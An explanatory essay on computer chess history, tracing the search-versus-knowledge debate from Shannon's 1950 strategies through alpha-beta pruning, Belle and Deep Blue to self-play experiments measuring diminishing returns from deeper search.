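# Search or Knowledge: What Computer Chess and Go Show About Crediting AI Progress

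## What was the dispute between search and knowledge about?

For about half a century, people who built and studied chess programs disagreed over whether the programs became stronger by examining more positions on faster machines or by holding better knowledge of the game. The argument reached its height in May 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match. That August, the magazine *Communications of the ACM* printed two assessments under the title *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997). Yasser Seirawan, a chess grandmaster, attributed the win to "brute calculating ability". The computer scientists Herbert Simon and Toshinori Munakata attributed most of the machine's improvement since its 1996 loss to Kasparov to "chess knowledge, not brute-force search".

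One of these claims explains a win and the other explains a year's improvement, so they are not quite about the same thing. Both also use words, "calculating" and "knowledge", that can each refer to several parts of a chess program. The easiest way to tell those parts apart is to follow a program through a single move.

### How a program picks a move

The program lists every legal move in the current position, then every reply to each move, then every answer to each reply. This produces a game tree, in which the nodes are positions, the branches are moves, and each layer is one ply, or one move by one player.

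A program would play perfectly if it could extend the tree to the end of every possible game, but Shannon (1950) calculated in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that this would take too long. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 continuations, and 40 moves by each side give about 10^120 possible games. A machine that checked one game every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

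So the program stops after a few plies and estimates who stands better. The formula that makes the estimate is the evaluation function. Shannon offered a crude one as an illustration, in which each bracket holds White's count minus Black's:

score = 200 (kings) + 9 (queens) + 5 (rooks) + 3 (bishops and knights) + 1 (pawns) − 0.5 (weak pawns) + 0.1 (legal moves)

Suppose White has an extra knight, Black has two extra pawns, White has one more weak pawn than Black, and White has five more legal moves. The score is 3 − 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the formula rates White ahead by about the value of a pawn. The king is weighted at 200 so that losing it outweighs any combination of other pieces. Shannon described the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 as rough guesses. The formula is hand-written knowledge because a person chose what to count and how much it matters.

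The minimax rule turns these estimates into a move. White wants a high score and Black a low one, so each White move is worth the score after Black's best reply. White then picks the move with the highest value. In the example below, White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the nine scores are invented.

| White's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Score after reply 3 | Value of the move |
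|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +1 | +6 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +5 | +2 | −7 |
| C | +3 | −6 | +8 | −6 |

White plays A. Move C could have led to +8, the best score on the board, but only if Black blundered.

The program can find that answer without all nine scores if it works through the table from the top left. After row A, White is sure of at least +1. The first reply to B gives −7, so B is worth at most −7 and the program can skip the other two replies. The first reply to C gives +3, which is still better than +1, but the second gives −6, so the program can skip the third. It chooses the same move after six evaluations instead of nine. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning, after the lower bound (alpha) and upper bound (beta) that the program tracks during the search. Hsu (1999), the designer of Deep Blue's chess chips, explained that a program needs only one good reply to a bad move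 to reject it.

The number of evaluations alpha-beta saves depends on the order in which it tries the moves. If the program had tried −6 first in row C, it would have needed only five evaluations. If it had taken the rows in the order B, C, A, it would have needed all nine.

### Why depth is expensive

If every position offers W moves, a tree d plies deep ends in W^d positions. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, gives about 35 as the average W in chess. With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta has to evaluate only W^(d/2) + W^(d/2) − 1 of the final positions, where an odd d rounds d/2 up in one term and down in the other. For the small tree above the formula gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, as it should. For chess it gives these figures:

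| Depth in plies | Final positions, plain minimax | Final positions, alpha-beta at its best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 6 | about 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | about 2.3 trillion | 3,001,249 |

Alpha-beta can search eight plies with only twice the work that plain minimax needs for four. Even so, the figures in the right-hand column rise steeply. The effective branching factor, b, is the factor by which each extra ply multiplies the work after all pruning, so the work for a search of d plies is about b^d. For alpha-beta at its best, b averages the square root of 35, or about 6. Simon and Munakata put Deep Blue's at four or five.

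By the same arithmetic, a computer k times as fast can search log k / log b plies deeper in the same time. If b is 6, doubling the speed adds about 0.4 of a ply, and a thousandfold speedup adds a little under four plies.

Stopping the search at a fixed depth also causes errors. In Shannon's example, an exchange of queens, the search ends just after White's queen captures Black's, so the formula scores White a queen ahead even though Black will recapture on the next move. The standard fix is quiescence search, in which the program keeps examining captures, and sometimes checks, past the depth limit and applies the evaluation function once the position is quiet. Either side may also decline to capture and accept the current score. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played about evenly against one without it that searched four plies deeper. Quiescence search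 usually multiplies the number of positions examined by two to four, while four extra plies can multiply it by a thousand.

Programmers also use search extensions, which lengthen particular lines within the main search. Marsland and Björnsson, in *From Minimax to Manhattan*, describe the common rule that when a move is forced, as when a player must get out of check, the program searches that line one ply further. Without good extensions, a fixed limit produces the horizon effect. Marsland shows a position in which Black cannot save the queen but can delay its loss by sacrificing pawns to block the attacking bishop. An eight-ply search may end after four pawns are lost but before the queen is captured, so the program scores the queen as safe.

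### Shannon's two strategies

In 1950 Shannon had no alpha-beta to reduce the computation that deep search required, so he distinguished two kinds of program. A Type A program examines every line of play to the same fixed depth. A Type B program follows forceful lines until the position settles, and drops moves that look pointless.

Shannon thought Type A would be both slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side meant about a billion evaluations, which would take more than 16 minutes per move even at a microsecond each. The search would still stop in the middle of a check or an exchange. Human masters examined far fewer positions. Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist, had asked chess masters to think aloud over a position, and in one of the sessions Shannon reproduced, the master considered 44 positions.

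Type B needed two extra tests. One decided whether a position was stable enough to evaluate, for instance by checking whether a piece was attacked by a less valuable one. The other scored each move to decide whether to explore it, giving high scores to checks and captures and requiring a higher score as the line grew longer. Shannon saw that this scoring could discard good moves too early, because a move that leaves a piece where the opponent can take it looks terrible but is sometimes the strongest on the board. Marsland, 36 years later, still called this kind of pruning "error prone and dangerous", though attractive because it saves work.

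Later writers mostly call Type A brute-force or full-width search and Type B selective search. A program with alpha-beta still counts as brute-force, because alpha-beta discards only moves that are provably irrelevant. In practice, programs mix the two types. Marsland found that chess programs of the mid-1980s all examined every move in the first layers of the tree and became selective further down.

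The Type B idea also makes it hard to separate search neatly from knowledge. A rule that prefers checks to quiet moves is chess knowledge, the sort a teacher gives a beginner, but it is part of the search rather than the evaluation function.

### Measuring an improvement

Before anyone can divide up the credit for an improvement, they need a measure of its size. In chess that measure is the Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo. It converts the gap between two players' ratings into a predicted score, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half. For a player who leads by D points, the formula in FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) (FIDE is the International Chess Federation) comes to:

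expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With no lead, D is 0 and the expected score is one half. For an expected score of 80 per cent, the formula equals 0.8, so 1 + 10^(−D/400) = 1.25. Then 10^(−D/400) = 0.25, and D = 400 × log₁₀ 4, or about 241 points. The conversion table in FIDE's regulations (2023) gives 240.

If a new version of a program scores 80 per cent against the old one, it has gained about 241 points. Unlike percentages, gains in points can be added together. A second gain of the same size would put the program 482 points above the original, and the formula predicts that it would score 94 per cent against that version.

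Ratings measure only differences among players who have met each other, directly or through common opponents. The formula that predicts results from those differences can also become inaccurate. FIDE compressed its rating list in March 2024 because actual scores no longer matched those in its table.

A bigger drawback for this question is that a rating doesn't show what caused it. A gain of 241 points looks the same whether it came from a faster chip or a better formula for king safety.

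### Four causes under two names

At least four things can produce such a gain. Faster hardware lets the program examine more positions per second. Better search algorithms change which positions it examines, so it can play better while examining the same number. Better evaluation gives more accurate scores to the positions where the search stops. The program can also get more preparation before it plays, through people's work or, if it learns, through more computation for training.

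Marsland and Björnsson similarly list search algorithms, hardware and chess knowledge as separate sources of progress. They add opening books, which chess masters prepare by hand, and databases that give the best move in endgames with five or fewer pieces. Both consist largely of work done in advance, which lets the program play certain positions without searching.

Effort is the hardest of the four to isolate, because it affects play only through the program's other parts. Hsu writes that more software work could have made Deep Blue two to four times faster, but that the team chose to put the work into chess knowledge instead. Someone who examined only the finished machine would miss that choice.

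The more common mistake is to treat search and hardware as one thing. Alpha-beta, quiescence search and search extensions are algorithmic ideas that work on any computer, and a program that has them beats one that lacks them on identical chips. According to Hsu, alpha-beta speeds up the search by as much as 40 billion times for a program that examines about 40 billion positions per move, as Deep Blue did in 1997. This speedup comes entirely from the algorithm and is the same square-root saving shown in the table above, at a greater depth.

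The algorithm achieves its full saving only when moves are ordered nearly perfectly. Programmers get good ordering by building in guesses about which moves tend to be strong. They usually have the program try captures first, because the refutation of a bad move is often a capture. This rule is a modest piece of chess knowledge, so part of the gain in speed comes from knowledge as well as from the algorithm.

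Saying that a program won "by search" doesn't tell us how it would have played on a slower machine. A program that owed its strength mostly to fast chips should play much worse without them, while one that owed it mostly to its algorithms should stay fairly strong. The clean way to find out is to change one cause, hold the other three fixed and play enough games to measure the difference in Elo. One complication, which Marsland and Björnsson note in passing, is that hardware and search methods often advanced together, because more powerful machines made more complex search strategies possible.

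### Whether the machine was intelligent

A separate argument from 1997 is easy to confuse with this one. Many commentators held that Deep Blue showed no intelligence because it searched millions of positions "blindly". McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, agreed that the machine was not intelligent, but his reason was that it could only play chess and could not even discuss the game it had just won. He thought the complaint about blindness was a fallacy, because any real explanation of intelligence will have to build it from small steps that are not themselves intelligent, such as, presumably, the operations of single neurons.

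Deciding whether Deep Blue was intelligent does not determine what caused its advance. Someone could call it intelligent and attribute the whole advance to faster chips, while someone else could deny it any intelligence and attribute the advance to better chess knowledge. Only measurements could settle these claims about causes.

On its website, IBM answered "no" to the question of whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, objected that the answer seemed to equate artificial intelligence with imitating human thought. He pointed out that the core of the machine's play was alpha-beta search with a heuristic evaluation function. Researchers in artificial intelligence had developed both in the 1950s, about four decades before IBM made the chips that ran them.

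## Why did fast, simple search overtake programs that imitated human players?

By the end of the 1950s programmers had both alpha-beta and evaluation functions, but for about fifteen years most of them wrote selective programs, Shannon's Type B, which searched only some of the moves. They chose this approach because human masters look at only a few moves and play well. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, call these programmers the "emulation camp". A rival "engineering camp" held that what works for people may not work for computers. Hsu and his colleagues belonged to the engineering camp and had built Deep Thought, the strongest chess machine of the late 1980s.

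### Choosing a few good moves

In *Chess Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon argued, like Shannon, that the tree grows too fast to check in full, so a program has to be selective about what it looks at. Their program had a list of goals, such as keeping the material balance or controlling the centre. It generated moves that served each goal and searched only those. (This is the same Simon who in 1997 credited Deep Blue's improvement to chess knowledge.)

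Between 1959 and 1962, Alan Kotok and four fellow MIT students, working under the computer scientist John McCarthy, wrote a program with a simpler filter. Programmers call such a filter a plausible-move generator. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kotok-McCarthy-Program*, it kept four moves at the first ply, three at the second, two at each of the third and fourth, and one at each of the next four. This left 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 lines of eight plies each, where plain minimax would have to search about 2.3 trillion.

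Richard Greenblatt, an MIT programmer who played chess well, thought those numbers were "incredibly wrong". The generator's ranking of moves is a rough, noisy guess, and the search can reveal that its third choice is better than its first only if the program examines several moves.

Greenblatt's program, MacHack VI, looked at many more moves. The Chess.com article *MacHack Attack* gives 15 moves at each of the first two plies and 9 at each of the next two. Its total of 127,575 for a five-ply search implies 7 at the fifth. Greenblatt also added fifty chess rules of thumb, according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*. In 1967 MacHack VI became the first program to play a person in a tournament, and it earned a rating of 1400, which the museum equates with a good high-school player. It had both more knowledge and a wider search than Kotok's program, so its success doesn't favour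 either approach.

Meanwhile Kotok's program, which McCarthy had taken to Stanford and improved, lost a four-game match by 3–1 to a program from the Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow. The Moscow program searched full-width and ran on the slower computer. Four games against an ageing opponent are weak evidence, but faster hardware can't explain the result.

### How a selective program blunders

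Suppose the program has to decide whether White's queen can safely capture a pawn. Black has 30 legal replies. One moves a rook next to White's king, giving check. White's only legal answer is to take the rook, and Black's queen then delivers checkmate.

The program gives each of the 30 replies a quick score without searching it. The rook move scores very low because it leaves a rook where White can take it. The program keeps the four replies with the best scores and drops the other 26, including the rook move. It then searches those four, perhaps to a great depth, and finds that White stays a pawn ahead in all of them, so it takes the pawn and loses.

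Searching deeper wouldn't have helped, because the program had already pruned the line that led to mate. A full-width program with almost no chess knowledge would have found the mate by looking four plies ahead.

Even a very good filter discards the critical reply too often. If it keeps that reply 99 times out of 100, and a game has 40 moves at which there is one to miss, the chance of getting through the game without missing any is 0.99^40, or about two in three. A program's worst move matters more than its average one because, as Greenblatt pointed out, losing a single pawn without compensation usually loses the game in strong play.

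Some researchers responded by trying to build a better filter. Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion, spent years on Pioneer, a program meant to reason about plans as a master does. It never competed in the computer championships, so it has no results to compare with its rivals'. In an interview quoted by the Chessprogramming wiki's *J. Biit*, Hans Berliner, another strong player, recalls writing his first program the way Greenblatt "said it ought to be done". In the 1970s Berliner accepted tree search for checking a promising move but objected to using it to discover one, because that produced trees with too many branches to search deeply.

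### The Northwestern program changes sides

David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University wrote the clearest account of a team abandoning selective search. Their selective program, Chess, won the first three North American computer chess championships, from 1970 to 1972, but they still thought poorly of it. In passages reproduced in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*, they wrote that version 3.6 played "low class C chess", a rating somewhere above 1400, and that they expected its luck to run out. The code was so messy that even the evaluation function was hard to find in the listing.

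The program's evaluation function scored the positions where the search stopped and also picked which moves to search earlier in the tree. Any gap in the chess knowledge built into it therefore harmed both the scoring and the choice of moves. In 1973, after a suggestion from their Northwestern colleague Peter Frey, Slate and Atkin rewrote the program from scratch and "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching".

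In January 1974 the new version, Chess 4.0, entered a tournament with 50 human players and scored 4½ out of 6. Wall (2020), in *CHESS x.x Chess Program*, rates that performance at 1736. That looks like a gain of perhaps 200 or 300 points over version 3.6, but six games give only a rough rating, and Slate and Atkin had changed more than the search. They had also added a library of 5,000 opening positions and moved the program's chess judgement into a separate module, where it was much easier to improve.

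The later 4.x versions also searched more efficiently. They used iterative deepening, searching to one ply, then two, then three, and using each result to decide which moves to try first in the next round. Marsland and Björnsson note that, even with the repeated searches, this often examines fewer positions in total than a single search to the final depth, because alpha-beta benefits so much from good move ordering. A transposition table stored positions already searched, so the program did not repeat the work when a different order of moves led to the same position. With the killer heuristic, the program first tried moves that had just refuted similar lines.

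Frey reports in *CHESS 4.5 and CHESS 4.6* that Slate and Atkin rated their program at about 1800 early in 1976. The program passed 2000 in 1979, after moving through several generations of Control Data computers. Hsu and colleagues report that programmers in the 1970s came to expect about 200 rating points from each extra ply of search and "scrambled for access to ever faster computers".

### Machines built for speed

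Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories went further and built Belle, a computer just for chess that generated moves in special circuits. At the 1980 world computer championship, Belle tied for first place with CHAOS, which Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search* describes as "one of the few remaining selective search programs". Belle then won the play-off. Marsland's *A Short History of Computer Chess* (1990) calls this win perhaps the best evidence so far that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge.

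The play-off is weaker evidence than that, because it was a single game in which both programs missed chances, and the tie that led to it points the other way. In 1983 Belle examined about 110,000 positions per second and CHAOS between 50 and 100. Being more than a thousand times faster should let a program search about four plies deeper. At 200 rating points a ply, Belle should have been about 800 points stronger and scored about 99 per cent against a program that differed from it only in speed. This estimate is rough, because the speeds date from three years after the event and a tournament is short, but CHAOS must still have made up much of the gap through its selective search and its slower, more careful evaluation.

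In its most famous win, in 1974, CHAOS beat Chess 4.0, which no other program had yet beaten, with a knight sacrifice that seemed to show deep understanding. But its programmers thought the move came from an unintended side effect in the code, so the win did not settle the debate in favor of knowledge over search.

The programs that followed Belle were all fast, but each also carried chess knowledge.

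| Program | Positions per second | Search | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAOS | 50–100 | Selective | Tied for first at the 1980 world championship |
| Belle | 110,000 | Full-width, special circuits | World champion 1980, master rating in 1983 |
| Cray Blitz | 100,000 | Full-width, Cray supercomputer | World champion 1983 and 1986 |
| Hitech | 120,000 | Full-width, 64 chips | North American champion 1985, rating above 2400 |
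| ChipTest | 400,000–500,000 | Full-width with singular extensions | North American champion 1987 |
| Deep Thought | 750,000 | Full-width with singular extensions | World champion 1989, rating 2552 |

Cray Blitz, written by Robert Hyatt, Albert Gower and Harry Nelson, began as a selective program that discarded some moves at every position. Marsland writes that the time saved often wasn't worth the risk. On a Cray supercomputer, the program could search every move and still use most of its computationally demanding chess knowledge. Faster hardware made the change of method possible, so it would be hard to say how much each contributed to the improvement.

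Hitech, which Berliner and Carl Ebeling built at Carnegie Mellon University, combined full-width search with chess knowledge, so it fits neither camp. Berliner had earlier objected to bushy trees, but Hitech searched them at full width, using one move-generating chip for each square of the board. Before each search, a program selected patterns relevant to the position on the board, and hardware recognisers checked for them at the end of every line. This let Berliner put in a good deal of chess knowledge without slowing the search. Hitech was only slightly faster than Cray Blitz, and nobody seems to have reported how it played with the recognisers switched off, so its results don't show how much the patterns contributed.

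ChipTest, by contrast, started with very little chess knowledge. Feng-hsiung Hsu, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, designed a single chip that generated moves ten times faster than Hitech's 64 chips, and he and his friends built a machine around it from parts worth no more than $1,000. It finished with only an even score at the 1986 North American championship. The next year it won every game, including one against Cray Blitz. By then it was faster and had singular extensions, a rule for searching further along any line in which one side has only one good reply. Hsu and colleagues write that this victory ended "the reign of pure brute force". Some selectivity had returned, but it now extended important lines instead of discarding moves.

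Deep Thought added a fuller evaluation function with about 120 adjustable weights, and its makers set most of them automatically. They took 900 games between masters and assumed that the position a master chose was usually better than the ones the master rejected. A program then took a few days to calculate the weights that best fitted those choices. In 1988 Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a grandmaster and former contender for the world title, and tied for first place in the same tournament.

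Hsu and colleagues admitted that the top commercial chess computers still had better evaluation functions, which had taken many years of work. One of them, Mephisto, beat Deep Thought at the 1989 North American championship. The loss let Hitech, which had about a sixth of Deep Thought's speed, tie with it for first.

### Levy's two matches

Programs that beat other programs could still lose badly to strong human players. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish International Master (the title below grandmaster), bet that no program would beat him within ten years. He won the bet by defeating Chess 4.7 in 1978, as the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* relates. In 1984 he played Cray Blitz, which had succeeded Belle as world computer champion. Levy won 4–0, even though Belle's master rating suggested that he and Cray Blitz were fairly close in strength.

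Levy had prepared specially, aiming for quiet, blocked positions with little to calculate, where the important consequences lay beyond the program's search. Marsland and Björnsson say that even the programs of 1997 could not plan long-term or assess long-term weaknesses, and that their opening books steered them away from closed positions for this reason. The Chessprogramming wiki quotes a contemporary review that called Levy's approach probably the best way to exploit "a thusfar very basic weakness of computer programs".

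The score exaggerates how well the plan worked, because Cray Blitz lost the second and third games through hardware failures, according to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The other two games still suggest that a program's rating against ordinary opponents can overstate its strength against someone who knows its weaknesses.

In December 1989 Levy played Deep Thought and lost 4–0. The loss may have had several causes. Deep Thought examined more than seven times as many positions per second as Cray Blitz, but Deep Thought's operator also told Levy that the team had added 30 new evaluation terms before the match, and the Chessprogramming wiki describes Levy as "rusty" and prone to blunders.

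### Racing fruit flies

Many artificial intelligence researchers disliked this outcome. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the field's *Drosophila*, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is simple enough to teach them about inheritance in general. McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had concentrated on breeding flies to race. There would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

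McCarthy named three things that people do but the champion programs did not. People ignore most moves. They reject a move by analogy once a similar one has failed, which an early Soviet program could also do. They divide the board into regions, analyse each partly on its own and then consider how the regions affect each other. McCarthy thought that harder problems than chess would need all three methods, and that people had not studied them because they were competing for titles. He conceded, though, that dropping the first method had made programs "work better", because early programs that ignored most moves sometimes discarded good ones.

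Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, used the same comparison more hopefully. In a 1981 interview quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*, he said the study of computer chess was as important as the early experiments on fruit flies, which had led to genetic engineering decades later. He wanted a science that "includes the technological work, but goes far beyond that". He worried that brute force produces good moves for reasons people cannot follow. In 1983, he and Danny Kopec wrote a report on this mismatch between machine representations and human concepts.

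The engineers had a good reply, which was that the methods borrowed from people had had their chance. Marsland writes that almost every method proposed by reputable AI experts had failed in chess, while simple ideas, hard work and a lot of public testing had succeeded. Frey, whose suggestion had set off the Northwestern rewrite, concluded that AI researchers should learn from computer chess, and the traffic did go that way in at least one case: iterative deepening later spread to theorem-proving. (Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" later turned this history into a general argument.)

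Murray Campbell's experience is also relevant to McCarthy's third point. For his doctorate under Berliner, Campbell wrote a program that divided pawn endgames into separate regions and then combined the solutions, much as McCarthy wanted, although it solved each region by brute force. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), he says the program gave very good results within its range but did not scale as he had hoped. He later worked on Deep Thought's evaluation function.

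One failed attempt doesn't prove that partitioning couldn't have worked, and McCarthy could fairly answer that far fewer people worked on it than on speed. But his complaint was mostly about what chess had taught researchers, and he largely agreed with the engineers about what made the programs stronger.

### What the tournament record can settle

The championship titles show that full-width search was good enough to win and that the selective programs of the time fell behind. They are much less useful for dividing up the credit, because early championships were small. In 1971 the Northwestern program won a field of eight with three victories. Even if all eight programs in such a field were equally strong, one would always have a perfect score after three rounds, provided winners were paired with winners and no game was drawn.

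Northwestern's eight titles in ten years can't be luck, but Slate and Atkin won three of them with selective search and five without it, so their skill and effort may have mattered more than either method. Kaissa, the Soviet program that won the first world championship in 1974, drew an exhibition game with Chess 4.0 that year and lost one to Chess 4.6 in 1977. Both teams had moved to faster computers in between, and Marsland similarly attributes the change to the American program's greater development and testing.

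The competitors weren't independent of one another. Campbell recalls that teams shared ideas after each annual tournament, and that he took some from Deep Thought to Hitech while working on both. A method that helped one team could therefore strengthen its rivals a year later, and the standings would not show that they had borrowed it.

McCarthy proposed a tournament that would remove at least one of these difficulties. Every program would run on the same model of personal computer and have one second for each move. The programs would still differ in their code and the work put into them, but nobody could win by bringing a faster machine.

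## Does searching deeper keep paying, and can knowledge replace it?

In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson ran a better-controlled test than the tournament McCarthy later proposed. He played Belle against copies of itself that searched to different depths, so any difference in score could come only from the extra depth or from luck.

### Belle against Belle

In 1982 Thompson set up versions of Belle that searched from three to eight plies, and each version played 20 games against the one a ply deeper. On average the extra ply was worth 246 rating points, which the Elo formula converts to a score of about 80 per cent. A year later he and Joe Condon had versions from four to nine plies all play one another, and the figure came to 217 points. Other teams tried the same thing with their own programs. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, collected the results:

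| Program and year | Depths in plies | Games per match | Average gain per ply | Equivalent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, 1982 | 3–8 | 20 | 246 | 80% |
| Belle, 1983 | 4–9 | 20 | 217 | 78% |
| Hitech, 1990 | 4–9 | 16 | 195 | 75% |
| Lotech, 1990 | 4–9 | 16 | 232 | 79% |
| Phoenix, 1996 | 3–9 | 20 | 228 | 79% |
| The Turk, 1997 | 3–9 | 80 | 200 | 76% |

*Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) gave the usual rule of thumb that a program searching one ply deeper than an otherwise identical program takes roughly 80 per cent of the points.

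Belle's strength rose in nearly a straight line as its depth increased. Almost everyone had expected the gains to shrink, because a program that already searches deeply has less left to find. If gains continued at 200 points a ply, a program rated 2200 would need three more plies to reach 2800, about the level of a world champion. With an effective branching factor of 6, that would take a computer 6³, or 216, times as fast. Researchers had made such forecasts since the late 1970s by comparing programs' tournament results with their speed, a practice Levy called "the meta-science of prediction in computer chess". Belle's matches seemed to provide stronger evidence for them.

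Even if the line were perfectly straight, hardware would bring diminishing returns, because each further 200 points would require six times as much computation as the last.

### Why the early figures are shaky

Twenty games are too few to measure the value of an extra ply precisely. If the deeper program scores 80 per cent, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 percentage points. The 95 per cent range therefore runs from roughly 62 to 98 per cent, which means an extra ply could be worth anything from 90 to more than 600 rating points. A real decline from one ply to the next could easily go undetected. Heinz reviewed all the experiments in the table and concluded that none had measured the differences in strength with any confidence. He estimated that detecting diminishing returns would take at least 1,000 games per match.

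Self-play probably also exaggerates how much searching deeper helps against other opponents. Two copies of a program evaluate positions in the same way, so the deeper copy finds most of what the shallower one finds, and more. An unrelated opponent has different weaknesses and can steer toward positions that both copies misjudge, as Levy did against Cray Blitz. An extra ply may not help much in those positions.

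This argument is based on how the matches work, and nobody in these experiments measured the size of the exaggeration. Measuring it would require playing the same two versions against a range of other opponents. The 200 points per ply that programmers had come to expect in the 1970s is a poor check, because their code was improving as well as their computers' speed.

### Diminishing returns, hidden and then found

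In Othello and checkers, the gains from extra plies did appear to shrink. The checkers evidence came from Chinook, which Schaeffer, Lake and colleagues (1996) describe in *CHINOOK* as the world man-machine champion. This evidence had the same weakness as the chess evidence. In a computer chess forum post titled *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*, Fierz (2003) calculated that Chinook's 40-game matches were too short to give statistically significant results. He then repeated the experiment and thought the conclusion was right anyway.

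Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) argued in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* that chess was no different from the other two games. They compared all three using a new measure they called the "noisy oracle". (In computer science, an oracle is an imagined source of correct answers, and a noisy one is sometimes wrong.) They concluded that the straight line in chess was misleading and came from peculiarities of chess and chess programs.

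They and their colleagues blamed two peculiarities in particular. Chess programs made many errors at depths up to nine plies, and their games against themselves were unusually long. Invented numbers show how this could hide a decline in the benefit of searching deeper. Suppose a game lasts 60 moves, and on each move the deeper program has a 10 per cent chance of catching a losing mistake that its twin can't see. It will catch at least one in 99.8 per cent of games. If another ply halves that chance to 5 per cent, the figure is still 95 per cent. Two more halvings lower it to 78 and then 53 per cent. The benefit per move shrinks from the start, but the match results show little of this at first.

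Heinz doubted that this argument would pass a proper statistical test, although he too was looking for diminishing returns. He ran a much larger experiment with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time. Both sides had the same opening book and the same amount of memory, and they played each opening twice with colours reversed. To check that the opening book was fair, he ran 2,500 games between identical eight-ply versions, and White scored 51.4 per cent. He then ran 14,650 games between versions whose search depths differed by one ply. The last column below leaves out the draws.

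| Match (plies) | Games | Deeper side won | Drawn | Deeper side lost | Rating gain | Share of decided games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 | 81% |
| 7 v 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 | 85% |
| 8 v 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 | 81% |
| 9 v 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 | 80% |
| 10 v 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 | 80% |
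| 11 v 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 | 79% |
| 12 v 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 | 75% |

The gain from an extra ply roughly halved between the top and the bottom of the table. A straight-line projection to 12 plies, based on the average of the first two steps, would have given a total gain of 1,148 points, but the seven measured steps add up to 880.

Heinz showed with 95 per cent confidence that the later steps in search depth were worth less than the earliest ones, but he couldn't say exactly how fast the gains were falling. Haworth (2003) recalculated the confidence levels and found them better than Heinz had reported. Heinz's method was cautious because it treated two draws as a win and a loss, which overstates the uncertainty when half the games are drawn.

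The main change was an increase in draws. The deeper-searching version of Fritz lost about as often at 12 plies as at seven, but it won less and drew more. Among games that somebody won, its share stayed near 80 per cent until the last match. Much of the decline may therefore reflect how hard it is to win at chess against an opponent that makes few mistakes, and a game with fewer draws might show a different curve.

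These results come from a single program, Fritz. "Depth" here means the number of rounds of iterative deepening Fritz was set to run. Within each round, it could still extend some lines and cut others short, so it did not search every line to the same ply.

### Counting changes of mind

Because self-play takes so many games, some researchers instead gave a program a set of positions and recorded how often its preferred move changed when it searched one ply deeper. If the move never changes, the extra ply makes no difference to play.

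Monty Newborn, a computer scientist, proposed in 1985 that the two measures move together:

gain from the next ply = gain from this ply × (rate of changes at the next ply / rate of changes at this ply)

If one ply is worth 200 points and the rate of best-move changes falls from 30 to 27 per cent, the next ply should be worth 180. Newborn's counts for Belle on 447 positions closely matched Thompson's self-play results. Heinz objected that a program could switch between two equally good moves forever without playing any better. He preferred to count "fresh" best moves, meaning moves the program had not ranked first at any shallower depth.

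For a while these experiments seemed to show no diminishing returns. When Newborn and Robert Hyatt ran Hyatt's program Crafty on 347 positions in 1997, each extra ply from nine to 14 changed its preferred move in about 15 to 17 per cent of positions. But with so few positions, each rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the test could have missed a slow decline. Steenhuisen (2005) later ran Crafty on larger sets, including 4,500 opening positions searched to 18 plies, and extended some searches to 20. He found that the chance of a new best move falls by roughly the same proportion with each extra ply, and faster in positions near the end of a game.

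In *Factors Affecting Diminishing Returns for Searching Deeper* (2007), Guid and Bratko ran Crafty and Rybka on more than 40,000 positions from world championship matches, at search depths from two to 12 plies. Rybka was the top-rated program at the time. They sorted the positions by each program's own score at 12 plies. The table gives the share of positions in which the best move changed.

| Program and type of position | From 2 to 3 plies | From 11 to 12 plies |
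|---|---|---|
| Crafty, score between 0 and 1 pawn | 36.0% | 23.2% |
| Crafty, score of 2 pawns or more | 37.4% | 17.9% |
| Rybka, score between 0 and 1 pawn | 28.6% | 19.0% |
| Rybka, score of 2 pawns or more | 22.4% | 12.2% |

The rate fell in every group, and the rate of fresh best moves fell even faster. In Crafty's nearly level positions, a fresh best move appeared 26 per cent of the time at four plies and 7 per cent at 12. A test set full of lopsided positions will show a lower rate at high depths than a set of close ones, which helps explain why earlier experiments disagreed.

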